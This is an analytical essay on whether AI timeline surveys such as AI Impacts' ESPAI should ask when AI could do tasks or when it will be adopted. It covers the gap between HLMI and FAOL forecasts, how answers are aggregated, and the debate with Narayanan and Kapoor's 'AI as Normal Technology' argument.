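# Should AI timeline surveys ask when AI could do tasks, or when it will be deployed?

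## How the surveys came to ask about feasibility

AI timeline surveys ask people, most often AI researchers, to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace led at AI Impacts, a research group, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People turn to such surveys to help them judge when AI will do a particular job. A transport minister might want to know this about truck driving, and so might a 30-year-old truck driver deciding whether to retrain.

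The question "When will AI drive trucks?" has at least two meanings. It can mean "When could a machine drive a truck as well as a person does?" or "When will haulage firms have machines driving their trucks?" The two dates may be years apart, because a firm has to buy the machines, insure them and satisfy a regulator before it can use them on the road.

A task is *feasible* for AI once AI could do it, whether or not anyone uses it for that, and a feasibility question asks when that will be. *Deployment* means putting an AI system to work in a real setting, inside or outside an AI company. *Adoption* is actual use, so an adoption question asks when, or how widely, people will use AI for something. *Diffusion* is the spread of that use through an economy or society, and the *adoption lag* is the time between a capability becoming feasible and its reaching a stated level of use. For example,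 hauling freight across Texas would be feasible for AI once a machine could do it without a human driver. The first firm to run such a machine on a paying route would have deployed it, and diffusion would be the spread from that route to most of the country's fleet.

Grace's surveys ask about feasibility and tell respondents to leave adoption out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on adoption, which advances more slowly than capability. If they are right, leaving adoption out matters a good deal.

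### Earlier wordings

Earlier surveys had also asked about ability. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom describe that poll and report their own, which they ran in 2012 and 2013 with 170 respondents from four groups. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that it would exist. The definition has no condition about price or use. They wanted a definition based on behaviour, and they avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought provoked resistance. They later wished they had specified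 what "most" meant, since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions most people work in.

In the summer of 2018, two years after the first ESPAI, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees of three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" at or above a typical human's level. These are percentages of tasks, not jobs, and AI might manage half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. Yet they defined "transformative AI" as AI that transforms society by *replacing* people in at least half of economically useful work. That definition concerns adoption, so measuring it with questions about feasibility assumes that employers will use AI for whatever it can do.

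### The ESPAI definition, clause by clause

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues adopted Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but set a higher threshold for it. They explain that they wanted to capture the widely discussed notions of "human-level AI" and "general AI". They define HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

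"Unaided" rules out human help, so a system that drafts every contract in a law firm while a lawyer checks each one does not count as unaided, however many firms use it. Wide use of AI can therefore come well before HLMI. An adoption lag makes sense only if the feasibility date and the deployment date are for the same capability.

"Every task" replaces Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". A single task that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the milestone, so the date depends almost entirely on the hardest work that people do.

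"Better and more cheaply" requires a machine to outperform human workers and cost less than they do. A robot surgeon that outperformed human surgeons at five times their price would fail the test. Whether a machine is cheaper depends on wages and the prices of chips and electricity, as well as the quality of the software. The definition doesn't specify whose wages count, or whether the machine's cost includes installation and insurance. Grace and colleagues hint at a motive for the condition when they write that AI would have "profound social consequences" if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively.

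Respondents must also "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. If a machine could weigh evidence better than any juror but a court would not accept it, respondents should count its ability and disregard the court's refusal. Respondents must decide for themselves how far this exclusion reaches. It is easy to apply to a priest, but much harder to apply to a nurse or a primary-school teacher.

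The last part is the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It tells respondents to ignore anything else that could delay or prevent the use of a working machine, such as law, habit, distrust and the time a firm needs to reorganise. The instruction dates from the first round. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* includes it in the definitions of HLMI and of an automatable occupation, and repeats it as a reminder when respondents name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated. The questionnaire in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats it word for word. Readers of the 2017 paper could easily miss it, though, because the main text prints only the first sentence of the HLMI definition. In the abstract, Grace and her co-authors also write of AI "automating all human jobs", which sounds like adoption.

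Some respondents get a question about occupations instead. It defines an occupation as "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The jury exclusion and the instruction about adoption apply here too. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once every occupation meets this standard, so that for each one "machines could be built" to do the work better than people and at a lower cost.

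The FAOL question requires only that machines "could be built", not that they exist, while the HLMI question asks for the probability of HLMI "existing". Read literally, FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents have put it decades later. The wording may partly explain this. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests workplaces without workers, and one version of the question asks how likely it is that this "will happen". The HLMI question also tells respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which the FAOL question does not. Before the FAOL question, but not the HLMI question, respondents give estimates for particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher and the job they chose as likely to be automated late.

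### A second standard for narrow tasks

ESPAI also has a list of narrow tasks, 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023, for which "feasible" has a different meaning. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a task counts as feasible if a lab with as many resources as any could get AI to do it within a year, supposing the lab wanted to. Respondents are to disregard whether any lab would want to.

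The standard for tasks no longer includes price. One task is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. A robot that did this at a cost of ten million dollars would meet the standard, but it would not count towards automating the retail salesperson, because that question requires the machine to be cheaper than a human worker. The standard also allows a year for development, so a task can be feasible before anyone has built a system for it. Even the tasks that sound commercial depend only on technical ability. A song has to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", but no radio station has to play it. Phone banking becomes feasible when a top lab could match human operators within a year, even if no bank has asked for the system.

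ESPAI's answers on narrow tasks therefore reflect almost entirely what respondents think about technology. Its answers on HLMI and FAOL also reflect their expectations about relative prices, so a respondent who expects expensive chips or falling wages has reason to give later dates even if they are no more doubtful about AI's abilities.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 the pool was everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of the 1,634 people whom Grace and her co-authors contacted replied. The 2022 round went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 responded. For 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 addresses, offered $50 and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. The invitation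 described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with a particular opinion. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round, which used the same kind of population.

The people surveyed write research papers. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore underrepresents the researchers most likely to have seen AI systems used in a business.

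Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. The software sends a person to either HLMI or FAOL, so nobody has to reconcile a date for all tasks with a date for all jobs. In 2023 the analysis covered 1,714 respondents on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. For each milestone the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two versions:

- In the fixed-probabilities version, the respondent gives the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
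- In the fixed-years version, the respondent gives the chance that the milestone arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a slip from 2016 that AI Impacts kept so that rounds would stay comparable.

Half the respondents see one version throughout the survey, and half see the other. The versions are logically equivalent, but people give later dates when they answer the fixed-years version. Grace and her co-authors combine the results because there is no clear evidence on which version is more accurate.

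Suppose that an invented respondent in 2023 expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are in fact the median raw answers that Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports for the fixed-probabilities version. Three points do not give a probability for every year, so the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. Its cumulative form is

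F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

where k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The analysts choose the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

For the invented respondent, the best values are close to k = 1.6 and θ = 15.4 years. The curve passes through 9.5% at 5 years, 51% at 20 and 90% at 50, very near the respondent's three answers. We can also read probabilities from the curve that the respondent never gave, such as a 24% chance by 2033.

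The fit is worse for other respondents, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who answered 90% for a date 150 years away, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined result barely changed.

To combine respondents, the analysts take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. If the invented respondent's curve gives 51% for 2043 and a second person's gives 10%, the mean is about 30%. Doing this for all respondents and all years produces the *aggregate forecast*, and the survey's "50% year" is the year in which that mean crosses 50%. This is not the average of the years that people named. In 2023 the analysts recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years, which would hugely inflate an average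 of dates but only lowers the mean probability.

### The case for asking about feasibility

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Grace defends asking AI researchers at all. She argues that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide. She gives no reason there for asking about feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues come closest to giving one when they concede that researchers know the technology and its past dynamics but may lack expertise in "non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI". That concession could support a case for asking about feasibility, but they do not make that case.

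An adoption date for driverless trucks depends on insurers, unions, state legislatures and the age of the existing fleet. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of these, so a survey that asked for the date would mix expert opinion on the technology with lay opinion on the rest. Grace and colleagues cite evidence in their 2017 paper that supports this concern. Long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware has been very regular, which gives technical experts a trend to work from. But adoption depends partly on politics, and a long study of political forecasting found that experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

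Feasibility answers are also more useful to policymakers. A legislature deciding whether to license driverless trucks gains little from a forecast that already includes each respondent's guess about what the legislature will do. Disagreement about adoption could also have almost any cause, which makes it harder to interpret than disagreement about feasibility, which is about machines and perhaps prices.

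This case is strongest for the narrow tasks, where the standard is what a top lab could do in a year. It is weaker for HLMI, where respondents need a view on relative costs. It is weaker still for occupations, because judging when machines could replace surgeons or shop assistants requires knowing what those workers do all day, and publishing at a machine-learning conference is no evidence of that knowledge.

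Respondents may not follow the instruction, either. AI Impacts tested the questions on people who talked aloud as they answered, and it lets a few randomly chosen respondents comment on how they interpreted a question. The rest give only numbers. Someone who writes "60 years" for surgeons may have been thinking about robots' dexterity or about hospital licensing boards, and the fitted curve is the same in both cases.

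## What researchers answered from 2016 on, and the gap between tasks and jobs

The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 round, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' dates have kept getting earlier. In each of the three previous rounds, researchers asked about HLMI gave a far earlier date than those asked about FAOL.

| Round | HLMI (every task), 50% year | FAOL (every occupation), 50% year | Difference |
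|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Some write-ups of the 2022 round give 2059 for HLMI, because AI Impacts later made small changes to its code and data cleaning.

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier over that same period. Grace and colleagues tested both of these later shifts among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version, and neither is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL). The 2023 survey also drew on four more publication venues, but this doesn't explain the shifts, because respondents from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Forecasts for narrow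 tasks changed far less. Their 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 repeated tasks moved later.

Answers to the two questions are much closer together at the 10% point than at the 50% point. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 (2029 in the previous round) and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later. Measured from 2023, HLMI was 4 years away at 10% and 24 years away at 50%, while FAOL was 14 and 93 years away. Respondents asked about FAOL therefore put it about 3.5 times as far off as HLMI at 10%, and almost four times as far off at 50%.

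### Why the order is a puzzle

Surgery is an occupation, but it is also something that people do, so we can count it as a task, if a complicated one. If every occupation counts as a task in this way, HLMI implies FAOL, because machines that outperform people at every task also outperform them at surgery, truck driving and all other jobs. The reverse need not hold, since machines might master every paid occupation and still fail at some task that nobody does for a living. So for any year t,

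P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t)

and HLMI cannot reach 50% first. Averaging makes no difference here: if each respondent's probabilities obey the inequality, the means obey it too.

In every round, the answers violate this constraint by putting FAOL later than HLMI. No respondent was inconsistent, because nobody saw both questions. But the two groups were randomly assigned and large (1,714 and 774 people in 2023), so chance could not plausibly explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know why it occurs. They acknowledge that an occupation might be made up of tasks rather than being a single task, but in that case HLMI should still mean that FAOL is close.

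Readers can easily miss the puzzle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as an example of how wording affects answers, but it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, the ability to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person. Under that definition there would be no contradiction, because machines would naturally master most professions before all of them. ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, so this does not explain the gap in its results.

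### What could produce the gap

Wording can change these answers a lot. In 2023, respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who saw the fixed-years version put it 34 years away, though both were given the same definition of HLMI and asked for the same curve of probability over time. For comparison, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The choice of version can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts split the respondents to each question evenly between the versions. But its effect shows that many respondents have no settled curve in mind, so other differences between the questions could matter a lot too.

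One such difference is that only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted. A researcher who feared a war that would halt AI research had a reason to give FAOL a later date. This may account for some of the gap, but probably not much, because the fear would have to be very strong to produce a gap this large. Suppose that FAOL respondents saw a 20% chance of a disruption that would rule out automation for good. Their probability for any year would be 80% of the HLMI figure, so it would pass 50% when the HLMI curve passed 62.5%. For that to happen in 2116, the HLMI curve would have to take 69 years to climb from 50% to 62.5%, after taking only 24 years to climb from zero to 50%.

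The earlier questions about particular jobs, which only FAOL respondents answered, look more important. Their dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than those for any of the 39 narrow tasks, and later than the HLMI group's date for "every task". They gave these dates before reading the phrase "full automation of labor", so the phrase can't fully explain the gap.

A respondent who has just given a date for one of the last jobs can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. HLMI respondents had no such prompt to look for hard cases. If this explains the gap between the groups, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered, and the HLMI date may be early because respondents did not consider what "every task" includes. That would fit an odd result from 2023, when the aggregate forecast put the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem,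 27 years away, three years after HLMI. Few HLMI respondents would have had that problem among their own four tasks, and some may have thought it beyond human workers too.

Respondents may also have understood "task" narrowly, as work with clear instructions and a clear end. Drawing up a hospital's staff rota is a task in this sense. Running the hospital is a job, and much of it consists of noticing what needs doing and taking responsibility for the result. A machine could then do every task on any list and still be unable to do the job. Another ESPAI question gives this reading some support. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. An area of AI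 such as speech recognition is more like a task than a job, so HLMI respondents may have been thinking of a collection of such abilities.

Or perhaps respondents included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, defined to cover only non-physical work. This is close to the 2047 date for HLMI, as we'd expect if HLMI respondents had mental work in mind. It is weak evidence, though, because the Institute's panel answered in spring 2026 and includes economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters as well as AI scientists.

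However, when FAOL respondents named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Apart from healthcare, these are mostly jobs done at desks or in laboratories. Someone who thought that robots' hands were the main obstacle would be more likely to name plumbers or roofers, though many respondents may have named jobs like their own.

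### If respondents were thinking of adoption

In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience of testing the questions, that some people may have taken FAOL "to require *adoption* of AI in automating occupations", contrary to the wording. They mention the physical-work reading in the same sentence. In the corresponding passage of the 2025 journal version, they mention neither reading. They suggest that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, or that other differences between the questions mattered, such as the assumption about science and the earlier questions on particular jobs.

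The adoption reading is plausible. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues describe FAOL as a "logically similar question that emphasized consequences for employment", and employment changes only when employers use the machines. A researcher who had just been thinking about surgeons may well have thought about hospitals and patients too, despite the instruction.

Suppose that every FAOL respondent read the question this way, and that every HLMI respondent considered only feasibility. The 2023 answers would then imply that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people from about 2047, but that people would still hold some of those jobs until about 2116. Some employers would be paying more for worse work for 69 years. FAOL requires *all* occupations, so this would be the adoption lag for the slowest job, and most jobs might be automated much sooner. Even so, a firm that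 kept its human staff would have to survive competition from firms that didn't, or be protected by law or customer loyalty. Some researchers may believe this, and there are serious arguments that adoption takes decades, but nobody asked these respondents whether they believed it.

Some of the data fit poorly with the idea that everyone was forecasting adoption. If people had added a long lag to their feasibility dates, the 10% date would also have moved by decades, but it is only ten years later. The implied lag also grew from 75 years to 104 between 2016 and 2022, then shrank to 69 in little more than a year, and nothing about hospitals or haulage firms changed enough in that year to justify the drop. The same group of people, given the same instruction, put the dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople around the mid-2030s. Respondents who expected such jobs to disappear within about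 a dozen years were either thinking of feasibility or expecting rapid adoption.

More plausibly, some respondents thought about adoption and others about feasibility. The average curve would then rise early because of the feasibility group and take a very long time to reach 50% because of the adoption group, as the FAOL curve does. But any other misreading that affected only some respondents would produce the same shape, so we can't tell from the existing answers how common the adoption reading was.

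### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski merged the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by about 2073 and 80% by 2103. These figures also depend on how he combined individual answers, because a plain average of AI Impacts' two curves would be below 75% in 2103. The FAOL curve is still below 50% that year, so the average would be under 75% even if the HLMI curve had reached 100%.

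The case for pooling is that the two groups are random samples of the same population and appear to have answered the same question. Anyone who quotes only the HLMI date leaves out nearly a third of the answers, the ones with later dates. Grace acknowledged this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), writing that the headline HLMI forecast was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL data. AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and we could combine HLMI and FAOL in the same way.

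But fixed-years and fixed-probabilities respondents were at least estimating the same thing. If one group estimated when machines could do the work and many in the other estimated when employers would use them, the average, 2073, is not an estimate of either date. An education ministry deciding what to teach might need both dates, and the average would hide the decades between them.

The FAOL answers are also less reliable. Respondents who saw the fixed-years version gave no probability for any date more than 50 years away, so their curves are extrapolated by 2116. This may be one reason the FAOL date changes so much between survey rounds. There is also no obvious way to weight the two questions. Counting each person once would give HLMI more than two-thirds of the weight, only because AI Impacts sent that question to more people.

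Pooling gives a reasonable rough summary of when researchers expect AI to surpass people at everything, provided the two original dates appear beside it. It is a poor choice for anyone who wants to separate feasibility from adoption, because the FAOL answers may mix the two in unknown proportions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

AI Impacts could find out how people read the question by varying one thing at a time. Every respondent would get the same milestone, the automation of all occupations, with the same assumption about scientific progress and no earlier questions about particular jobs. The software would then choose one of three wordings at random:

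- A feasibility version would ask when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody used them.
- An adoption version would ask when machines *will* be doing at least 90% of the work in every occupation that exists today.
- A control version would keep the current FAOL wording.

If the control group's dates matched those of the adoption group, and the feasibility group gave much earlier ones, the adoption reading would be the likely explanation. If the control and feasibility groups agreed with each other and both gave dates decades later than those for HLMI, the cause would be something else. Two more groups could help find it. One would get the feasibility version with "task" in place of "occupation", and the other would get the current wording after the usual questions about surgeons and truck drivers. If as many people took part as answered HLMI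 or FAOL in 2023, each of the five groups would have about 500 members, which should be enough to detect differences of decades. The difference between the feasibility and adoption groups would also show how long researchers expect adoption to lag behind feasibility, which ESPAI has never measured directly.

To help explain the numbers, AI Impacts could extend its talk-aloud tests to a few randomly chosen respondents from each group. After recording their dates, the interviewer could ask, "Suppose a machine could do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, but no hospital had bought one. Did your answer count that job as automated?" Interviewers could then show some respondents both the HLMI and FAOL questions and ask them to reconcile their dates. Those who moved the dates together had probably taken both questions to describe the same event. If respondents kept the dates 70 years apart,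 they could explain what they expected to happen in between.

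## The argument that adoption sets the pace, and the replies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but no faster than people and organisations can change.

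### From methods to use

The essay divides the path from a discovery in AI to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some causes of delay.

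| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without AI | Unreliability, and the last steps in making a product usable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning curves and safety |
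| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The gap between methods and applications is widest where mistakes have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the work. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which improved the technology further. But the loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving they could add at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in many offices, where much of what people know is not written down. Developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

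Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about what happens after a capability exists, so their argument does not require AI research to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they told readers not to treat disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a reason to agree with them, or a breakthrough the next day as a reason to disagree.

### Dangerous work, exams and factories

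Narayanan and Kapoor expect especially long delays where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work they helped list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complex model will fail outside testing.

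Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis from the health-records company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in Epic's tests the tool was in effect relying on the doctor's own diagnosis.

The sepsis tool did not work, which shows that a laboratory result can be wrong about feasibility itself. The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence for a long adoption lag. Courts and insurers may have kept the old methods because newer ones predict people's futures hardly any better. If so, they have no superior system to adopt.

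The essay's case against benchmarks is similar. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers, whereas preparing a court filing takes judgement, and good lawyers can disagree about the result. Automating filings would change the profession far more, but exams measure that ability worst. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies that give AI to professionals in realistic conditions. By early 2025 these generally showed modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them, though some occupations, such as translators and copywriters, had lost many jobs.

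For the last stage, adaptation, they cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Firms could learn what worked only by experimenting.

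In the International Monetary Fund magazine article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) similarly argues from the history of steam, electricity and computing that AI's full economic effect will take time and depend on how people organise its use. But the history of electricity is not a reliable guide to how many years AI will take. Edison's customers needed new wiring and new buildings, while a firm that wants a chatbot usually already has computers and an internet connection.

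### How fast is use spreading?

Generative AI has spread very fast, by the usual figures. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of these people used it infrequently. Workers used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which translates into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that people get about 25% more done during the hours when they use AI (0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 0.25). A computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so buying one showed a greater commitment. Survey writers therefore have to specify how much use counts as adoption, because the 2024 data could support either "already here" or "barely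 begun".

In their September 2025 guide they add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but many will ignore it. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch, and apparently only 200 million a year later. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

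The last figure also weakens their argument. They report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. One company's redesign removed most of the delay without users having to learn anything. This fits their view that products matter as much as methods, but it fits less well with the idea that diffusion can go only as fast as people change their habits.

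A reader commenting on the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* accepted several of its points about misleading statistics but thought it still underestimated diffusion. The reader pointed to AI revenue, which has grown at some of the fastest rates ever. Revenue is a better measure than a count of users, because people seldom keep paying for something they don't use. But it could come from a few heavy users, such as software firms, while most of the economy changes little.

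The figures on working hours are more than two years old, and use has probably grown a lot since. If it had grown fivefold, AI would now be used for 2.5% to 17.5% of working time. The lower figure would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades, but the upper one would be hard to reconcile with it.

### Why they reject AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would have the sudden effects many people expect. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), an essay for the same newsletter under its old name, AI Snake Oil, they argue that people would disagree about whether a system qualified, and that firms would still have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose success nobody who saw a nuclear explosion could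 doubt, and whose weapon changed world politics at once.

They also argue that the usual definitions fail. Some define AGI by *behaviour*, which in practice means benchmark scores. These make AGI easy to recognise but reveal little about its effects. Others define it by *impact*, as OpenAI did in 2018 when it wrote of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would certainly matter, but the objection is that this definition describes the world rather than a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If society refuses, AI can't do the job, however clever it is. Testing in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs would therefore be "a category error".

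HLMI resembles OpenAI's definition, with "every task" in place of "most economically valuable work". But AI Impacts has partly anticipated the objection by telling respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. A respondent can set aside the rule against the experiments and ask whether the machine would do the research well if somebody allowed it. That question makes sense for the medical researcher, but it is harder to apply to a judge or a chief executive, whose work consists largely of exercising authority that others have granted.

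### What follows for surveys

Neither essay mentions AI Impacts or its surveys, so applying Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to ESPAI is an inference. The forecasting question they criticise by name is on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040. Their complaint about exams applies only partly to ESPAI, because HLMI is a far harder test than any exam.

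The argument about stages carries over more easily. Even if the 2023 aggregate forecast is exactly right and HLMI arrives in 2047, we still don't know when output or employment will change. The effects could come later, because firms take time to reorganise, or much earlier, because machines might do most tasks long before the hardest one. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AGI is not a milestone* that AI will probably transform society long before it matches people in every respect. So it would be a mistake to add electricity's 40 years to 2047 and expect the effects in 2087.

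For a single occupation, the feasibility date is the earliest possible date for full replacement, because machines can't take over all of a job's work before they are able to do it. Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". His forecast is about feasibility, and his advice about employment follows from it only if hospitals replace radiologists soon after machines surpass them. Projections instead showed the profession growing for decades. Narayanan could find no identified capability at which radiologists still outperformed AI that would explain this growth, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, researchers may have had a good reason to put FAOL later than HLMI.

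### AI inside AI companies

An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready, without having to persuade outside customers such as hospitals or haulage firms to adopt it. Its engineers already know the system, so the adoption lag for this use could be close to zero. If the model speeds up research, the company gets a better model sooner, and the cycle repeats. This possibility, *recursive self-improvement*, is central for the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a critic of the essay.

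METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to estimate how large the effect might be. Its *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, and also notes significant disagreement about how to interpret the measurements so far. METR (July 2026) compared two sets of researchers' estimates of how much AI had raised their own productivity, which were around fourfold in the report that accompanied the model Mythos Preview and around twofold in METR's own study. Both reports urge great caution, and METR explains that an experiment to measure the effect accurately would be very difficult to run.

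Even a correct figure for productivity would overstate the effect on the pace of research. Suppose half of a project's time goes on people's work and half on waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the people four times as fast, the project takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its former time, so research moves 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes them twice as fast, research moves 1.33 times as fast. The true share of waiting could be larger or smaller, and AI might also choose better experiments, so these numbers only illustrate how far productivity and the pace of research can differ.

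Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect the acceleration to run into limits, such as the cost of computing and the need for real-world data, and that faster progress in methods would leave the later stages as slow as before. But in *AGI is not a milestone* they concede that self-improvement could lead to "some discontinuities in impact" even if wide diffusion takes longer, and they call for early warning systems. In their guide, they add that if AI does achieve self-improvement, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

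Some dangers also require capability but very little diffusion. One group that used AI to help build a biological weapon could do enormous harm while most firms were still experimenting with chatbots. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, since the group would have to use it, but their claim that effects take decades is not reassuring here. They reply that the best defences lie outside the model, for example in screening orders for dangerous materials. That is a good reason to build the defences, but a government still needs a feasibility date to know how soon it will need them. The essay also leaves out military AI, where a few users could matter a great deal.

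### Could AI shorten the lag?

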